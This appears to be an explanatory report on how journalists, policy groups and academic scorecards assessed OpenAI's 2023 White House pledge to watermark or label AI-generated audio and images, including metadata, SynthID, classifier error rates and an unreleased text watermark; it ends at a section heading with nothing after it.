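# How outside reviewers judged OpenAI's 2023 White House watermarking pledge

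## What OpenAI promised in 2023 and what it had built by mid-2024

On 21 July 2023, OpenAI and six other American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on the safety, security and trustworthiness of their products. In the fifth, the provenance pledge, they promised to mark AI-generated audio and images so that people could tell where the material came from, and to build tools to recognise it. By then a fake photograph or a cloned voice could pass for a real one, and officials worried about fraud and deception. The White House set up no body to check whether the companies kept their word, so journalists, academics and people who tested the tools themselves did the checking.

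The other founding signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft. Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

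### The wording of the pledge

The pledge takes up one paragraph of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). It contains four promises, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided it the same way when they built a 30-indicator scorecard of the signatories:

- to mark audio, using "robust provenance, watermarking, or both";
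- to mark visual content in the same way;
- to develop tools or APIs (interfaces that other software can call) that determine whether a given piece of content came from the company's own system;
- to work with other companies and standards bodies on a shared technical framework.

The mark has to identify the service or model that made the content. It need not identify the user.

Because the pledge asks for provenance, watermarking, "or both", a company can satisfy it by attaching a signed record to its images without changing the pixels. The record must be "robust", but the document does not define that word.

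The pledge does not cover text, which was easy to miss at the time. DW's *AI: White House says tech giants agrees to watermark content* listed text among what the companies would watermark, although the White House official in the same article mentioned only audio and visual content. The September fact sheet again left this unclear by referring only to "content".

The scope clause is harder to apply. Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document gives GPT-4, three rival language models and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. OpenAI's next image generator, DALL-E 3, seems to qualify, since OpenAI introduced it in *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT* as its most capable image model. The document names no speech model for comparison, so it is unclear whether a voice generator is "overall more powerful"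 than GPT-4. The version that the second group of companies signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), changed the threshold to each company's own best model, which brought in companies working behind the frontier.

The duty to mark applies only to publicly available systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed". Read literally, this exempts DALL-E 3, because OpenAI released it in the autumn of 2023 and had no marking system for images until February 2024. On the same reading, a company that never finishes a marking system never has to apply one, though it would still have broken the promise to develop it. The pledge also exempts content that people can readily tell from reality or recognise as a company's AI output, and its example is the default voices of AI assistants.

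The commitments include no deadline, test or penalty. The companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

### How marks and detectors work

OpenAI compared provenance metadata, watermarks and detection classifiers for images in a case study for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that publishes guidelines on synthetic media. The company found that none of the three met all of its goals (OpenAI, 2024).

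Provenance metadata is a signed record attached to a file. For an AI-generated image, software records which tool made it and what happened to it afterwards, such as a crop or a change of format. The company signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with suitable software can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has altered the record after it was signed. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of software companies, camera makers, news organisations and others, which calls the records Content Credentials. Because signatures are so difficult to forge, a valid record is very strong evidence of where a file came from.

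The label's weakness is that it can be removed. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI joins Meta in labeling AI generated images*, OpenAI acknowledged on its help page that metadata is "not a silver bullet" and that most social media platforms remove it from uploaded images. The label therefore tends to be lost just as an image starts to reach strangers. Even when it survives, it is of little use to people whose browser or app does not display it.

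A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID, which OpenAI adopted for its own images in 2026, is the best documented of the signatories' watermarking systems. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks. An encoder slightly changes a finished image, in a pattern that people should not be able to see. A decoder later estimates whether a suspect image contains the pattern, without needing the original for comparison. The watermark can also carry a short message, for instance to distinguish one generator from another. Because the encoder works on finished images, Google can use it with any image model. By October 2025, the company had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way.

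A watermark decoder reports a match only when its confidence passes a threshold set in advance. Lowering the threshold catches more marked images that have been degraded, but it also flags more unmarked ones. To compare watermarking systems, Gowal and colleagues set each one to wrongly flag one unmarked image in a thousand, then counted the marked images it missed. Designers also face a second tradeoff, because a stronger or longer message is harder to hide. Compression and routine editing can weaken the mark, and a determined attacker may be able to remove it or forge it on a genuine photograph. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult.

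A detection classifier doesn't need a mark in the image. Developers train a model on many images from a particular generator and many from elsewhere, until it picks up statistical differences between the two groups. Given a new image, the model estimates the likelihood that the generator made it. OpenAI chose to build a classifier first because this method works on files that have lost their metadata or never had any. The estimates can be wrong, however, as OpenAI had already learned with text. It released a classifier for AI-written prose in January 2023 and withdrew it that July, the month of the pledge, because its accuracy was low and people might rely on it for consequential decisions.

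Gowal and colleagues go further and argue that detectors of this sort are generally less reliable than provenance methods, and that images will become even harder to trace by detection alone as generators improve. They work for a company with a watermark to promote, but OpenAI now takes a similar position. Its 2026 help page on image provenance describes metadata and the SynthID watermark as complementary, because metadata holds more detail and the watermark is more likely to survive. According to the page, an image with neither signal may still have come from OpenAI. Microsoft researchers likewise concluded that no single technology reliably separates AI-generated from authentic media, according to Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026).

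### OpenAI's tools in mid-2024

OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*, posted on 7 May 2024 and updated on 4 August, is the fullest account of what the company had built. It covers DALL-E 3; the video generator Sora, which the public could not yet use; and Voice Engine, a speech model that can imitate a person from a 15-second recording. The table follows this post except for the Sora classifier, which comes from a February 2024 statement in CRN's *OpenAI: We'll Help You Detect Videos Made With Sora GenAI Tool*.

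| Product | Provenance metadata | Watermark | Detection classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | In public use, on images from ChatGPT and the API | None mentioned | Limited testing by approved researchers |
| Sora | Planned for the broad launch | None mentioned | In development |
| Voice Engine | None mentioned | Limited testing, in the preview of custom voices | None mentioned |

Only one of these entries describes something the general public could use. Silicon Republic reported that OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to DALL-E 3 images on the web on 6 February 2024 and promised it for mobile users by 12 February. By August, the metadata also showed edits that users made in ChatGPT. OpenAI later kept its promise on Sora. All Sora videos carried C2PA metadata, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), though the product has been unavailable since April 2026.

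By mid-2024, OpenAI had a reasonable case that it was supporting shared standards. It joined the C2PA's steering committee on the day of the May post, and it launched a $2 million fund with Microsoft for public education about AI, including provenance standards.

It is less clear what OpenAI had built for audio. In March 2024 its *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) described a watermark that would trace "any audio generated by Voice Engine". That should have covered a lot of audio, because the same model already powered ChatGPT's voices and a public text-to-speech API. But the company's later statements mention the watermark only in connection with the small preview of custom voices: the May post, a letter from Makanju (2024), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, to Senator Mark Warner, and OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety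 research* (2024). None makes clear whether speech from the public API carried the watermark, and none offers outsiders a tool for detecting it. OpenAI could have argued that ChatGPT's preset voices fall under the exemption for AI assistants, but that argument is weaker for the API, which lets developers put those voices on their own websites.

OpenAI announced its image classifier in October 2023 and in May 2024 invited research labs and research-oriented journalism nonprofits to apply for access. Social media platforms did not have it yet. In Platformer's *Inside OpenAI's new plan for fighting deepfakes*, OpenAI's Sandhini Agarwal said the company wanted to understand the tool better "before it's let loose in the wild". That was a sensible precaution after the text classifier failed, but it fits poorly with the pledge, which promises mechanisms "that enable users to understand" what is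 AI-generated. OpenAI conceded in its case study that the public cannot use a classifier to check an image's origin unless the company grants access. However, the pledge's sentence about tools does not specify who must be able to use them, so a reviewer could score this part either way.

### What the classifier's error rates mean in practice

OpenAI reported that, in its internal testing, an early version of the classifier caught about 98% of DALL-E 3 images. In the same tests, it wrongly flagged less than about 0.5% of images not made by AI, and it misidentified between 5% and 10% of images from other companies' AI models as DALL-E 3's work.

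These sound like good numbers, and for some purposes they are. How good depends on how common DALL-E 3 images are in the pile. Take 10,000 images of which 100, or 1 in 100, come from DALL-E 3, and suppose that the other 9,900 are ordinary photographs and drawings. The classifier catches 98 of the 100. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5% it also flags about 50 of the 9,900. That makes roughly 148 flagged images, of which 50 are false alarms:

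49.5 ÷ (98 + 49.5) ≈ 34%

So about a third of the flags would be wrong, from a tool that errs on at most one ordinary image in 200. (OpenAI put the rate below 0.5%, so a third is closer to a ceiling than a best guess.)

The share of mistaken flags rises when some of the images come from other AI generators. If 1,000 of the 9,900 images come from rival models, the classifier wrongly attributes 50 to 100 of those to DALL-E 3, on top of about 45 false alarms among the remaining 8,900. Between half and three fifths of all flags are then mistaken. Many of the mistaken flags would still be on AI-generated images, which may be enough for a reader who only wants to know whether a picture is real, but OpenAI pledged a tool that recognises its own output.

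A flag is more reliable for a journalist checking a single suspicious picture than for a platform scanning everything its users upload. If half of the images that reach the journalist are from DALL-E 3, only about one flag in 200 is a false alarm, ignoring images from rival generators. In the August update, OpenAI made the same point about its unreleased text watermark, saying that even a low false-positive rate leads to many false accusations across a large volume of text.

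### Ng's test of voluntary regulation

Within days of the announcement, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2023) argued in *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments!* that most of the eight commitments were so vague that the White House and the companies could declare success without doing much new. He made an exception for the promise to identify AI-generated content, which he thought was concrete enough to measure and therefore a fair test of whether the government's soft approach to regulation worked.

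Ng also argued that marking can lose a company customers, since a business that buys AI-written marketing copy may not want readers to know. A company is at a disadvantage if it is the only one marking its output, and a joint promise reduces that pressure. His example is text, which the pledge does not cover, but a buyer of AI-generated pictures might feel the same way. Ng also thought the signatories had the engineers to do the work. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a news item from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, also singled out watermarking as the one commitment that was not relatively easy to fulfil, and complained that the agreement included no way to check who had kept it.

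Ng proposed sorting the companies after three or six months into those with a robust watermarking system, those with a weak one that is easy to bypass, and those with none. The six-month mark was 21 January 2024. By then OpenAI had released DALL-E 3 and announced a classifier that nobody outside the company could use, but it did not start adding metadata to its images until about two weeks later. At six months, it therefore belonged in the group with no system for images. By May it belonged in the weak group, judging by OpenAI's own account of how easily metadata is lost.

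That grading is harsher than the pledge's wording supports, since the pledge sets no six-month deadline and accepts metadata in place of a watermark. Ng was right that this commitment is easier to check than those listed alongside it. But Wang and colleagues found that the commitments give no criteria for when a company has done enough, so anyone grading OpenAI had to supply their own.

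## Reviews at one year, based on what the companies said

A year after the first seven companies signed, Melissa Heikkilä asked each of them for details of what it had done. Six replied, including OpenAI, and Inflection declined to comment. Outside experts reviewed the replies for her, and MIT Technology Review published the assessment on 22 July 2024 as *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago* (Heikkilä, 2024).

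Heikkilä rated the companies' work on the provenance pledge "Good", although she described watermarking as "experimental" and "still unreliable". OpenAI would have been in the weak group on Ng's scale, which measured how easily people could bypass a system. Both judgements can be right, because Heikkilä was grading progress, but a reader who saw only the word "Good" might have assumed that the watermarks worked.

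### How OpenAI compared with the other signatories

The table combines Heikkilä's findings with what the companies told Senator Mark Warner and the public in 2024 about their work against election deepfakes. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, summarised those statements company by company.

| Company | Watermark | Provenance metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID, for images, audio, text and video | Member of the C2PA; looking to build its standard into products |
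| OpenAI | Speech from Voice Engine | C2PA metadata for DALL-E 3 images and Sora videos |
| Meta | Stable Signature for images, AudioSeal for speech | Read metadata to label AI images on its platforms; joined the C2PA's steering committee in September 2024 |
| Amazon | Images from its Titan generator | Working to adopt C2PA |
| Microsoft | None mentioned | C2PA metadata in its most popular consumer image generators |
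| Anthropic | None | None |

Anthropic's row looks worse than it is, because its Claude models produced text, which the pledge does not cover.

OpenAI trailed Google on watermarks, which Google had for four kinds of content, while Heikkilä named none in OpenAI's images. OpenAI was ahead on metadata, since it already attached Content Credentials to its images and Google was still planning to. Taking a screenshot removes that metadata, which was the only mark on a DALL-E 3 picture. The pledge allows either method, but Google's watermarks were more useful to people who see a picture after several others have reposted it.

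OpenAI was also behind Amazon on the promise to provide a tool that recognises a company's own output. Customers of Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, could check an image for the Titan watermark. The tool worked only on Titan images, which is all the pledge requires. OpenAI's classifier recognised DALL-E 3 images, but only testers the company had approved could use it.

Heikkilä credited OpenAI with four measures: the Voice Engine watermark, the classifier, and metadata on DALL-E 3 images and on Sora videos. At the time, only the DALL-E 3 metadata was in general public use. That doesn't make OpenAI's account false, but the list doesn't distinguish small trials and future plans from a finished product.

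### What the experts doubted

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who later worked on an academic scorecard of the signatories, told Heikkilä that it was unclear whether the companies would have taken these steps anyway. In OpenAI's case, the dates don't show whether the pledge prompted it to act. It began adding C2PA metadata to DALL-E 3 images in February 2024, more than six months after signing the pledge. But the C2PA standard predated the pledge, and OpenAI signed a separate agreement on election deepfakes that same month.

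Bommasani also questioned whether marking content addresses the social harm that makes people want to know its source. For example, a company could keep every part of the pledge without helping a voter who gets a phone call in a candidate's cloned voice. An inaudible watermark helps the voter only if somebody checks the recording for it, and a careful forger will use a generator that adds no mark.

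Brandie Nonnecke, who directs the CITRIS Policy Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that the companies were "writing the exam" by which they were judged. OpenAI's classifier is a fair example, since the company chose the test images, ran the test and published the error rates. Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan School of Information, saw some good practices in how the companies handled their own products, but she thought the companies were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and the protection of rights.

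The White House was more satisfied. Its spokesperson, Robyn Patterson, told Heikkilä that the administration was grateful for the companies' progress and that the president was still calling on Congress to pass bipartisan AI legislation.

### A harsher review of the same year

Another one-year review, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, called adherence to the commitments "patchy". It did not examine watermarking, so it doesn't contradict Heikkilä's "Good". It is useful here because the main critic in it, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, compared what the companies had set up with what they had promised.

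The signatories had promised incentives for people to find problems in their AI systems. OpenAI had a bug bounty program, which paid outsiders for reporting flaws, but Stein-Perlman pointed out that it excluded problems with the models themselves, which the commitment covered. Google, Microsoft and Meta included models but left out important safety concerns, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules). He thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, often with weak measures, because the wording was so vague that even a bounty with many exclusions arguably complied.

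The same reasoning applies to the provenance pledge, which doesn't define "robust". OpenAI marks its images, but the marks mostly don't survive ordinary sharing, so a reviewer's verdict depends on whether they check for the mark's presence or its durability.

Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that the companies had put together "the trappings" of responsible development without much follow-through. He also said poor transparency made compliance hard to track. For instance, companies reported testing their models for dangerous behaviour, but outsiders didn't know the results or exactly what the tests covered.

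### The Brennan Center's ratings of a different pledge

In February 2024, OpenAI and 26 other AI companies and social media platforms signed the AI Elections Accord at a security conference in Munich. The accord contains eight commitments against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The first overlaps with the provenance pledge because it covers watermarks, signed metadata and classifiers. It is looser than the pledge because the signatories agreed only to keep investing in provenance technology and to work toward attaching machine-readable information to AI-generated content.

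A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated the signatories on each commitment. It based the ratings on the companies' replies to Warner's letter of May 2024, their progress updates on the accord's website that September, and their answers to the center's own request in December. OpenAI responded all three times.

OpenAI's provenance work got a "met" all three times. OpenAI and Google both got an overall "met" on all eight commitments. On provenance, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also got an overall "met", while Anthropic and Inflection got "partially met".

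These are excellent marks, but the full name of the top rating was "commitment met per self-report". According to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the reviewers assumed good faith and did not check the companies' claims against outside information. A company earned "met" by claiming specific actions that covered most of the accord's examples. In 65.5% of the cases that received the lowest rating, the company had not submitted a report.

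The overall rating was also generous, because the Brennan Center kept the best of the three results for each commitment. On detecting deceptive content, it rated OpenAI "partially met" in May, noting that OpenAI had not yet deployed its classifier, and "partially met" again in September. The third rating was "met", which became the overall result. The evidence listed for that rating was a process for disclosing vulnerabilities and the automatic refusal of forbidden requests, neither of which helps anyone recognise a fake image that is already circulating.

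Inflection received its "partially met" rating on even less evidence. It told the center that it was researching ways to mark content, but conceded that "we do not yet have a formal watermarking system in place".

The center had also asked the White House signatories about their 2023 commitments. It published the answers, but its ratings cover only the accord. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, reported that the company's newer image and video models add invisible watermarks and that the images also carry C2PA metadata. Google wrote that SynthID now covered text and video from its Gemini app, and called such tools "still nascent and case-specific".

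OpenAI answered on 16 January 2025, almost eighteen months after signing the pledge. By then it had released Sora, and it reported C2PA metadata on Sora's videos and on all DALL-E 3 images. Little else had changed since the previous summer. Voice Engine was still in a research preview, the company was still gathering feedback on its image detector from approved researchers, and it mentioned no watermark for images.

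In the letter, OpenAI also described its bug bounty under the commitment on vulnerabilities, with rewards from $200 to $20,000. It did not say whether the program covered flaws in its models, a gap that Stein-Perlman had criticised six months earlier but that a reviewer relying on the letter alone would have had no reason to ask about.

The Brennan Center acknowledged this weakness, writing that outsiders often could not verify the progress companies reported. It recommended that signatories of future accords pay into a common fund for independent audits. Its ratings are good evidence that OpenAI reported more fully than most companies, but not of how well OpenAI's content marks worked.

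### The text watermark that OpenAI did not release

In early August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing internal documents and people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had a tool for detecting ChatGPT's writing but had not released it. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024) summarised the story, saying that staff had debated the project for about two years. The tool had been ready for about a year, and releasing it was reportedly "just a matter of pressing a button". It used a watermark invisible to readers and was said to be 99.9% effective with enough text, though that figure alone does not show how often it would wrongly flag human writing.

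The documents also described two surveys from April 2023, according to a Journal passage quoted in *4th August 2024* (Willison, 2024). In one, a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned, people supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, a survey of ChatGPT users, 69% believed that the technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't.

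OpenAI responded by updating its May post. It confirmed that the watermark existed and described it as highly accurate, even after local changes such as paraphrasing. It gave several reasons for holding it back:

- Anyone could defeat it by translating the text or rewording it with another company's model. Another trick was to have ChatGPT put a special character between every two words and then delete the characters.
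- It could stigmatise people who use AI as a writing aid, such as non-native English speakers. This would be a problem even if every detection were correct.
- Even rare errors would add up to many false accusations.
- Audio and visual content carried higher risks, so OpenAI had put it first.

The first reason is weak on its own, because OpenAI released image metadata that was at least as easy to remove. The risk of false accusations is a better reason, since a student could fail a course because of one, while nobody is accused of anything because a picture lacks a label. The post did not mention the risk of losing users, which the Journal's documents suggest was also part of the debate.

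Willison, a software developer, thought this commercial worry was reasonable. He argued that a watermark might make sense if ChatGPT were the only tool of its kind, but a determined cheat could switch to one that added no mark. A company acting alone would lose customers and stop very little cheating. Ng had expected a joint promise to ease this problem, but the one the companies made left out text. Google had by then extended SynthID to text, so OpenAI would not have been the only company marking it, though people could still turn to many other models.

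Some coverage treated the unreleased tool as a test of the White House pledge. The Columbia Journalism Review discussed the two together and quoted a promise to ensure that "users know when content is AI generated". That wording comes from the White House's summary, which does not limit the promise to any kind of content. The commitment itself covers only "audio or visual content". OpenAI and Google used the commitment's wording in their answers to the Brennan Center, while Inflection used the broader summary.

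OpenAI's decision to withhold the watermark did not break the pledge as worded. Critics could still fault the decision on other grounds, such as the harm to teachers or the company's professed commitment to transparency. OpenAI now watermarks ChatGPT's text in the EU, but only to comply with the EU AI Act.

The episode also shows how much a review can miss when it relies on what companies choose to report. When Makanju described OpenAI's watermarking experiments to Warner in May 2024, her only example was audio. That was a fair answer to a letter about election deepfakes, but the most detailed account of the text watermark, including the survey of users, came from leaked documents.

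## The academic scorecard of sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, searched the companies' public documents and scored what they found, whereas Heikkilä and the Brennan Center relied on what companies chose to tell them. They published the results in 2025 at AIES, an AI ethics conference. OpenAI came first among the sixteen signatories and got full marks on the provenance pledge. The full marks are harder to defend than the first place, because OpenAI claimed less in the only source cited for that score than the researchers gave it credit for.

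### How the scoring worked

The researchers turned 30 short passages from the eight commitments into yes-or-no indicators, two to seven per commitment. For sixteen companies, that made 480 scores. A company earned a point if its own published documents showed it had done what the passage described. A zero meant only that the researchers had found no such evidence. A company could therefore keep a promise and still score zero, since only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything.

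For each company, the researchers first collected blog posts, technical reports, usage policies and similar documents. They then ran a standard query for every indicator through Perplexity, an AI search service, and read the pages it found. They excluded anything they gathered after 31 December 2024. They also excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis, arguing that this was fairer because each company could then control its score through what it published. As a result, independent tests of whether a watermark worked could not affect the score.

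Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and gave a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this rate "substantial agreement", which is a little generous for yes-or-no questions. Two people who each said yes at random about half the time would agree on about half the answers, so the scorers' agreement was roughly midway between chance and perfect. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

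### OpenAI's narrow lead

OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points. The table shows the top four companies and Apple, which came last and had signed only five months before the cut-off. The right-hand column shows each score recalculated without the four provenance indicators.

| Company | All 30 indicators | Without provenance (26) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 (83.3%) | 21 (80.8%) |
| Anthropic | 24 (80.0%) | 20 (76.9%) |
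| Google | 23 (76.7%) | 19 (73.1%) |
| Microsoft | 22 (73.3%) | 18 (69.2%) |
| Apple | 4 (13.3%) | 4 (15.4%) |

One point separates each of the top four companies from the next. The two scorers initially disagreed on a quarter of all the scores, so the order of these four doesn't mean much, but the gap between them and Apple is large enough to be meaningful.

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Wang and colleagues found this striking, but the scoring partly explains it. Membership earned a company two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks.

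Wang and colleagues' average score for the sixteen companies differs slightly between versions of their paper. It is 54% in the conference version's abstract and 53.3% in its text, although the sixteen scores printed in that text average 52.5%. The average is 52.3% in an earlier, longer version with appendices and 53% in the abstract of a later revision.

The discrepancy is larger for the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The conference abstract gives an average of 17% for that commitment, while the text gives 22.9%. Palantir probably accounts for the difference. The text lists it among eleven companies with no points, but the longer version's appendix gives it all three points by default because it does not build frontier models. Those three points raise the average from 16.7% to 22.9%.

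OpenAI scores 83.3% in both full versions of the paper, but the longer version is inconsistent about whether it leads alone. The text also gives Anthropic and Microsoft 83.3%, while a grid gives them 80% and 73%.

### The same full marks for OpenAI and Google

Four of the 30 indicators cover the provenance pledge. The longer version's appendix lists the evidence behind each score.

| Indicator | Evidence for OpenAI | Evidence for Google |
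|---|---|---|
| Robust provenance or watermarking for audio | "Tamper-resistant watermarking" on its audiovisual content | SynthID |
| Robust provenance or watermarking for visual content | The same watermarking | SynthID |
| Tool to recognise the company's own content | Classifier for DALL-E 3 images | SynthID's detector |
| Work on a shared technical framework | Joined the C2PA | Contributed to Partnership on AI's framework for synthetic media |

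Both companies scored 100%, so the scorecard cannot tell them apart, although OpenAI's image metadata was easier to remove than Google's watermarks.

The criteria explain why this made no difference. To earn a marking point, a company had to develop and implement provenance or watermarking for content from "any" of its publicly available models, so one marked product was enough even if others had no mark. The word "robust" appears in the names of both marking indicators but not in their criteria, so a mark that disappears when someone reposts a picture earned as much as one that survives. The third indicator required only that the company develop a tool, not that the public be able to use it.

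A graded scale could have distinguished between the two companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses grades and an independent review panel, but it covers AI safety as a whole, so a company's overall grade doesn't show how well it marks its images.

### Where the 92.2% average came from

Companies did better on provenance than on any other commitment. Fourteen scored 100%, Stability AI scored 75% and Apple scored 0%:

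(14 × 100 + 75 + 0) ÷ 16 ≈ 92.2%

Eight of the fourteen companies got their marks by default, because their main models made no audio or images: Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI. This makes the industry look closer to finishing the job than it was. Wang and colleagues openly describe such companies as satisfying the indicators "vacuously". It would have been better to leave them out of the average, since it is unfair to penalise a company for failing to mark pictures it doesn't make and misleading to count it as a success.

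The appendix gives Salesforce no point for a recognition tool, noting that the researchers found no evidence, yet the results put the company at 100%. Scoring Salesforce at 75% would lower the overall average to 90.6%.

The remaining eight companies did make audio or images. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI scored 100%. Stability AI lost a point because the researchers found no mark for audio. Apple had said it intended to label AI-generated images in their metadata, but the researchers found no evidence that it had done so. For these eight, the average is:

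(6 × 100 + 75 + 0) ÷ 8 ≈ 84.4%

The paper gives 83.9%. The longer version gives the same figure but counts seven such companies, which doesn't produce 83.9% either. The error is small, and provenance still scores well above the next-best commitment, public reporting, at 64%.

For indicators tied to a particular model, the researchers looked at each company's flagship at the end of 2024. OpenAI's was o1, a reasoning model that writes text, so the default rule they applied to Anthropic would have given OpenAI all four provenance points automatically. They looked at OpenAI's image and voice products instead, which was more informative, but its score would have been 100% under either approach.

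### Checking OpenAI's marks against their source

For both marking points, the researchers cited OpenAI's May 2024 post and wrote that the company "has implemented tamper-resistant watermarking on their generated audiovisual content".

OpenAI did use the phrase "tamper-resistant watermarking" in that post, but to describe methods it was still developing, with audio as the example. It reported only one watermark in use, on speech from Voice Engine, and none on images or video. Two years later, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance* that it was adding SynthID watermarks to its images.

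So the stated reason for the visual point is wrong. The point may still be right, because the pledge accepts provenance metadata in place of a watermark, and the same post describes metadata on every DALL-E 3 image. The verdict on each of the four points depends on how strictly one reads the pledge. Under the lenient reading in the table, OpenAI only needed to have built something relevant and put it to some use. Under the strict reading, it needed a mark that survives ordinary sharing, in a product open to the public, and a recognition tool that the public can use.

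| Indicator | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Audio mark | Holds: Voice Engine had a watermark | Fails: the product was in a limited preview |
| Visual mark | Holds: DALL-E 3 images carried C2PA metadata | Fails: the metadata is easily lost |
| Recognition tool | Holds: OpenAI had built an image classifier | Fails: only approved testers could use it |
| Shared framework | Holds: OpenAI sat on the C2PA's steering committee | Holds, for the same reason |

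The audio point is the weakest because it doesn't meet the researchers' own criterion, which requires a publicly available model. OpenAI's broader March 2024 claim about the Voice Engine watermark would have been better evidence, but the company's later statements left its scope unclear.

The point for visual content is much better justified. A strict reader would deny it only by taking "robust" to mean hard to remove. Someone who took the word to mean hard to forge would award the point, because the metadata is signed. The first meaning suits the purpose of the pledge better, since people can't use a lost label to find out where a picture came from.

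The classifier is a closer call, because the pledge says companies will "develop" tools and OpenAI had developed one, although it covered images and not audio or video. There was also a simpler argument for giving OpenAI credit. The researchers credited Microsoft for Content Credentials Verify, a tool that lets users inspect the metadata on DALL-E images made through Microsoft's cloud service, and OpenAI's own images carried the same kind of metadata. That argument would have answered the objection about public access, but such a tool doesn't help once the metadata is gone.

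OpenAI gets four out of four points on the lenient reading and one on the strict reading. The strict score would cut its total from 25 to 22, behind Anthropic and Google if their totals stayed the same. Google would probably keep its two marking points because SynthID is part of the content. Anthropic would keep all four of its points because it makes no audio or images, and it would take first place. This is another reason to keep default points out of a ranking.

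A smaller correction is reasonable. On the evidence cited, the researchers should have withheld the audio point and kept the other three, with a different justification for the visual point. OpenAI would then have 24 points, the same as Anthropic.

### Was a lenient standard fair?

Wang and colleagues say that, because the commitments were vaguely worded, they gave companies credit for "constructive steps" that met a minimum standard of public accountability, even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

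This is a good defence of the classifier point, since the pledge doesn't specify who must be able to use the tools. It is less convincing for the marking points, because the pledge does include the word "robust", however vague. It doesn't address the claim about audiovisual watermarking, which is a factual mistake regardless of how high the standard was.

The researchers were stricter about the commitment to help citizens understand AI. They denied OpenAI the point despite its $2 million education fund with Microsoft, because the fund's description mentioned understanding what AI can do but not its nature, limitations or impact, which the commitment also lists. If they had read the provenance pledge that closely, they would have had to decide what "robust" meant.

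The researchers' reliance on company documents may have led them to give OpenAI another doubtful point. They credited the company with extending its bug bounty to problems with its models, citing the program's 2023 announcement. Stein-Perlman had criticized the program for excluding such problems, but the researchers could not use that criticism under the rules because it had appeared in the press.

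Still, Wang and colleagues were more sceptical than the Brennan Center's reviewers, who assumed good faith. Wang's team rejected some of the companies' claims about their own compliance. Meta, for example, said it had shared information with others by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave it no credit because they counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. They also published a reason and a source for each score, so an outsider can find and correct the mistake about OpenAI's watermarks.

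The researchers say their results largely agree with the MIT Technology Review assessment, but they don't fully corroborate it because the two reviews weren't fully independent. Bommasani, one of the four researchers, also commented as an expert for Heikkilä's article, and the researchers thank Heikkilä in the paper for discussions. Both reviews also relied on OpenAI's own descriptions of largely the same measures. Heikkilä used the company's reply to her questions, and the researchers used its public post. Neither review tested whether the measures worked.

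### What the researchers recommended

Wang and colleagues made three recommendations for future commitments. The first was to state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. For the provenance pledge, that could have meant specifying which edits a mark must survive and who must be able to check for it. The strict and lenient readings of OpenAI's record would then have differed much less.

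They also recommended tailoring commitments to particular companies or to their roles in the AI industry. A promise to mark images would then apply only to companies that generate them, so default points would be unnecessary. The White House partly adopted this approach in its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties based on the platforms they ran.

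Finally, they wanted commitments that the public could verify. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists its promises and what it has done about each, but noted that such a page doesn't prove compliance. They suggested that each company publish a report six months after signing and make clear what it had changed because of the commitments.

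## Tests of working tools, and OpenAI's move to Google's watermark

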